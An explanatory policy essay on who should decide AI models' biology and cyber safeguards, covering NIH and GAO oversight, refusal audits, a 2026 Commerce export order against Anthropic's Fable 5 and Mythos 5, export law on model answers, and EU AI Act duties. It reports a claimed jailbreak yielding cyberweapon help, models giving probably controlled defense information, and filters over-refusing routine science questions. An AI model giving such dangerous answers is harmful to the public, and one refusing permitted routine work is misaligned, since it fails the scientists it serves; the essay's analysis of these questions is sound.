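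GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, gives each side some support. The auditors found broad agreement that research on enhancing pathogens can be dangerous, but no agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. They also found that the research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, which could be useful in an outbreak even if it led directly to no vaccine.

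Much depends on the agencies' guidance, which was due by November 17 under the shorter deadline. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. The 40 projects were still suspended in September, and under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, whether they can resume depends on requirements that the agency had not yet set. The policy appeared more than 14 months after the executive order that called for it.

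### Appeals, errors and audits

A company can change its rules much faster. Anthropic diverted nearly all biology questions from Fable 5 in June and began allowing many of them in August, for users worldwide. Neither decision required a regulator's permission. The July policy mostly binds people who accept federal money, and they can read its requirements before applying. A chatbot that a laboratory relies on may answer a question one month and refuse it the next.

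Neither system gives people much chance to appeal. The July policy has no procedure for challenging the independent body's recommendation, though the funding agency makes the final decision and the applicant can revise the project. The government also has to name the reviewers and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. If a classifier blocks a scientist's question, the scientist can reword it, try another model or complain to the company, which then judges its own rule. A company couldn't hold a hearing for every blocked question, but it could hold one for a banned account or a rejected trusted-access application. IBBIS, which controls the protein project's data, already lets rejected applicants contest its decisions.

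Mistakes in biology oversight are easier for outsiders to see. When reviewers allow a dangerous paper, other scientists can read it and object. NIH's current rules, which it has proposed replacing, require institutions to report significant accidents in research with engineered genetic material, and the public can obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (NIH, 2026). But the risk reviews themselves are less open. GAO found that the health department does not always share key information about them. In 2023, GAO asked the department to disclose more about who conducts its departmental reviews and how they apply the criteria, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

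When a model gives a dangerous answer, usually only the user and perhaps the developer see it. Users know when a model refuses them but cannot tell how often it refuses other people. Anthropic publishes refusal rates and misuse reports, but it chooses what to include.

Under the July policy, the independent body may audit up to 25 percent of the attestations in which researchers deny that their work raises gain-of-function concerns. If it audits that many at random, a researcher who files one attestation a year has a 76 percent chance of being audited at least once in five years.

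Nobody could check a quarter of a chatbot's answers, but experts could check 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and estimate the share that were mistaken to within about three percentage points, provided they agreed on what counts as a mistake. Random samples are much less useful for finding dangerous answers that got through, because these are too rare to show up reliably in a small sample. To find them, auditors would have to attack the safeguards and examine suspicious accounts. Outside groups already attack safeguards, but examining accounts requires records that only the company holds.

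### The export order on Fable and Mythos

The US government has already overruled a company's decision to offer a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed who sent the letter.

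The dispute concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes the two accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the letter had given no details of the government's concern.

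The Commerce Department later exempted a list of organizations from the restrictions on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. On June 30 it withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

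Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Scientists might reasonably want a similar process from Anthropic when it blocks their work.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used a procedure that lets it tell one company, without public consultation, that a particular export now needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether there was any export. Fable's users receive answers to their requests, but not the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because existing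 controls had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later without settling the legal question.

### When an answer may be an export

Export law might also apply to individual answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law controls certain technical information based on its content, whether a person or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model gave information that probably qualified as controlled in at least one category of defense equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

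On this view, the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to install. It could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering.

Export law exempts published information, so a journal article that anyone can read may be exempt while a model's private answer on the same subject may need a license. An answer written for one person is not automatically "published", and it may combine facts that no publication has put together. Publication can therefore remove a restriction under export law, even though the usual worry in biology is that publication gives dangerous knowledge to too many people.

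Experts may need hours to decide whether information is controlled, while a classifier must decide in seconds. The decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a user can misstate. Just Security therefore recommends focusing on the most sensitive technologies and considering what foreign models already provide. Rozenshtein also thinks answers are arguably covered. But Harvard Law Review points out that the June order restricted the models themselves and did not specify any controlled items that their answers would help someone develop.

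### The hydrogen-bomb article

An order to withhold information may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. American courts strongly disfavor prior restraints, which are government orders that prevent publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive*, a judge did stop a publication. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design no matter who produces it. In March 1979 the judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against the article. He thought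 publication could cause grave and irreparable harm, and that wrongly allowing it would be worse than wrongly restricting the press.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional, so the case is a weak precedent. It suggests that a judge might block publication of one text if the danger is extreme, but the injunction did not keep the information secret for long.

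Courts have not settled how these principles apply to a model. They would have to decide whether its answers are protected speech and, if so, whether the developer or the person asking can claim the protection. Warren could read Morland's article before ruling on it, but an order against a model would cover answers that don't exist yet, most of them harmless, which makes it look like a broader restraint. The government could reply that it is regulating a service that performs technical work on request. The June 23 lawsuit argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from government control.

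The First Amendment limits the government, so a scientist has no claim under it when a company decides on its own to refuse a request. The scientist might have a claim if officials coerced the company into refusing.

### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can do this, and the European Commission also uses it when judging companies that choose other methods.

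*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, finds that companies still have considerable discretion. They use different tests, baselines and reporting formats, so the EU's AI Office has trouble comparing their results. Most evaluations focus more on a model's public version than on trusted-access programs. The AI Office also has little information about how companies respond when they discover a new biological risk.

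GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, separate evaluations of trusted access, and reports on how well safeguards withstand misuse. It also wants companies to monitor models after release, report incidents, and state in advance what they will do if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Stating this in advance would leave a company less free to reconsider its safety rules just before releasing a profitable model. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance or a revised code. All of them concern how companies manage risk in general, and none would give a biologist a way to challenge a refusal.

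### How much to leave to companies

Companies can act quickly and know their own systems well. The July policy allows 90 days for a normal review, while a developer may need to block a new jailbreak within hours. Its engineers can examine the failed request, change the classifier and measure how many harmless questions the new version blocks. Government intervention can be clumsy. The June order withdrew a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order may also have been political, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

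But a company judges a risk that falls mostly on other people. It loses customers if its model refuses too much, and may lose them to a less careful competitor if it tests for too long. It may also lack intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. By contrast, the H5N1 board received a classified briefing before its second vote, and the July policy gives intelligence agencies a chance to inform the independent reviewers. Even a careful company cannot set rules for its rivals, and FAR.AI found that safeguards differ widely between companies.

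Speed and technical knowledge are good reasons to let companies operate and repair their filters, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger the public should accept. That decision rarely has to be made within an hour, and it depends on more than engineering. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for any government power over frontier models. Days before the June order, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favoritism. Either proposal could prevent a dangerous release or an arbitrary ban, but neither would do much to help a toxicologist when a filter keeps blocking routine questions.
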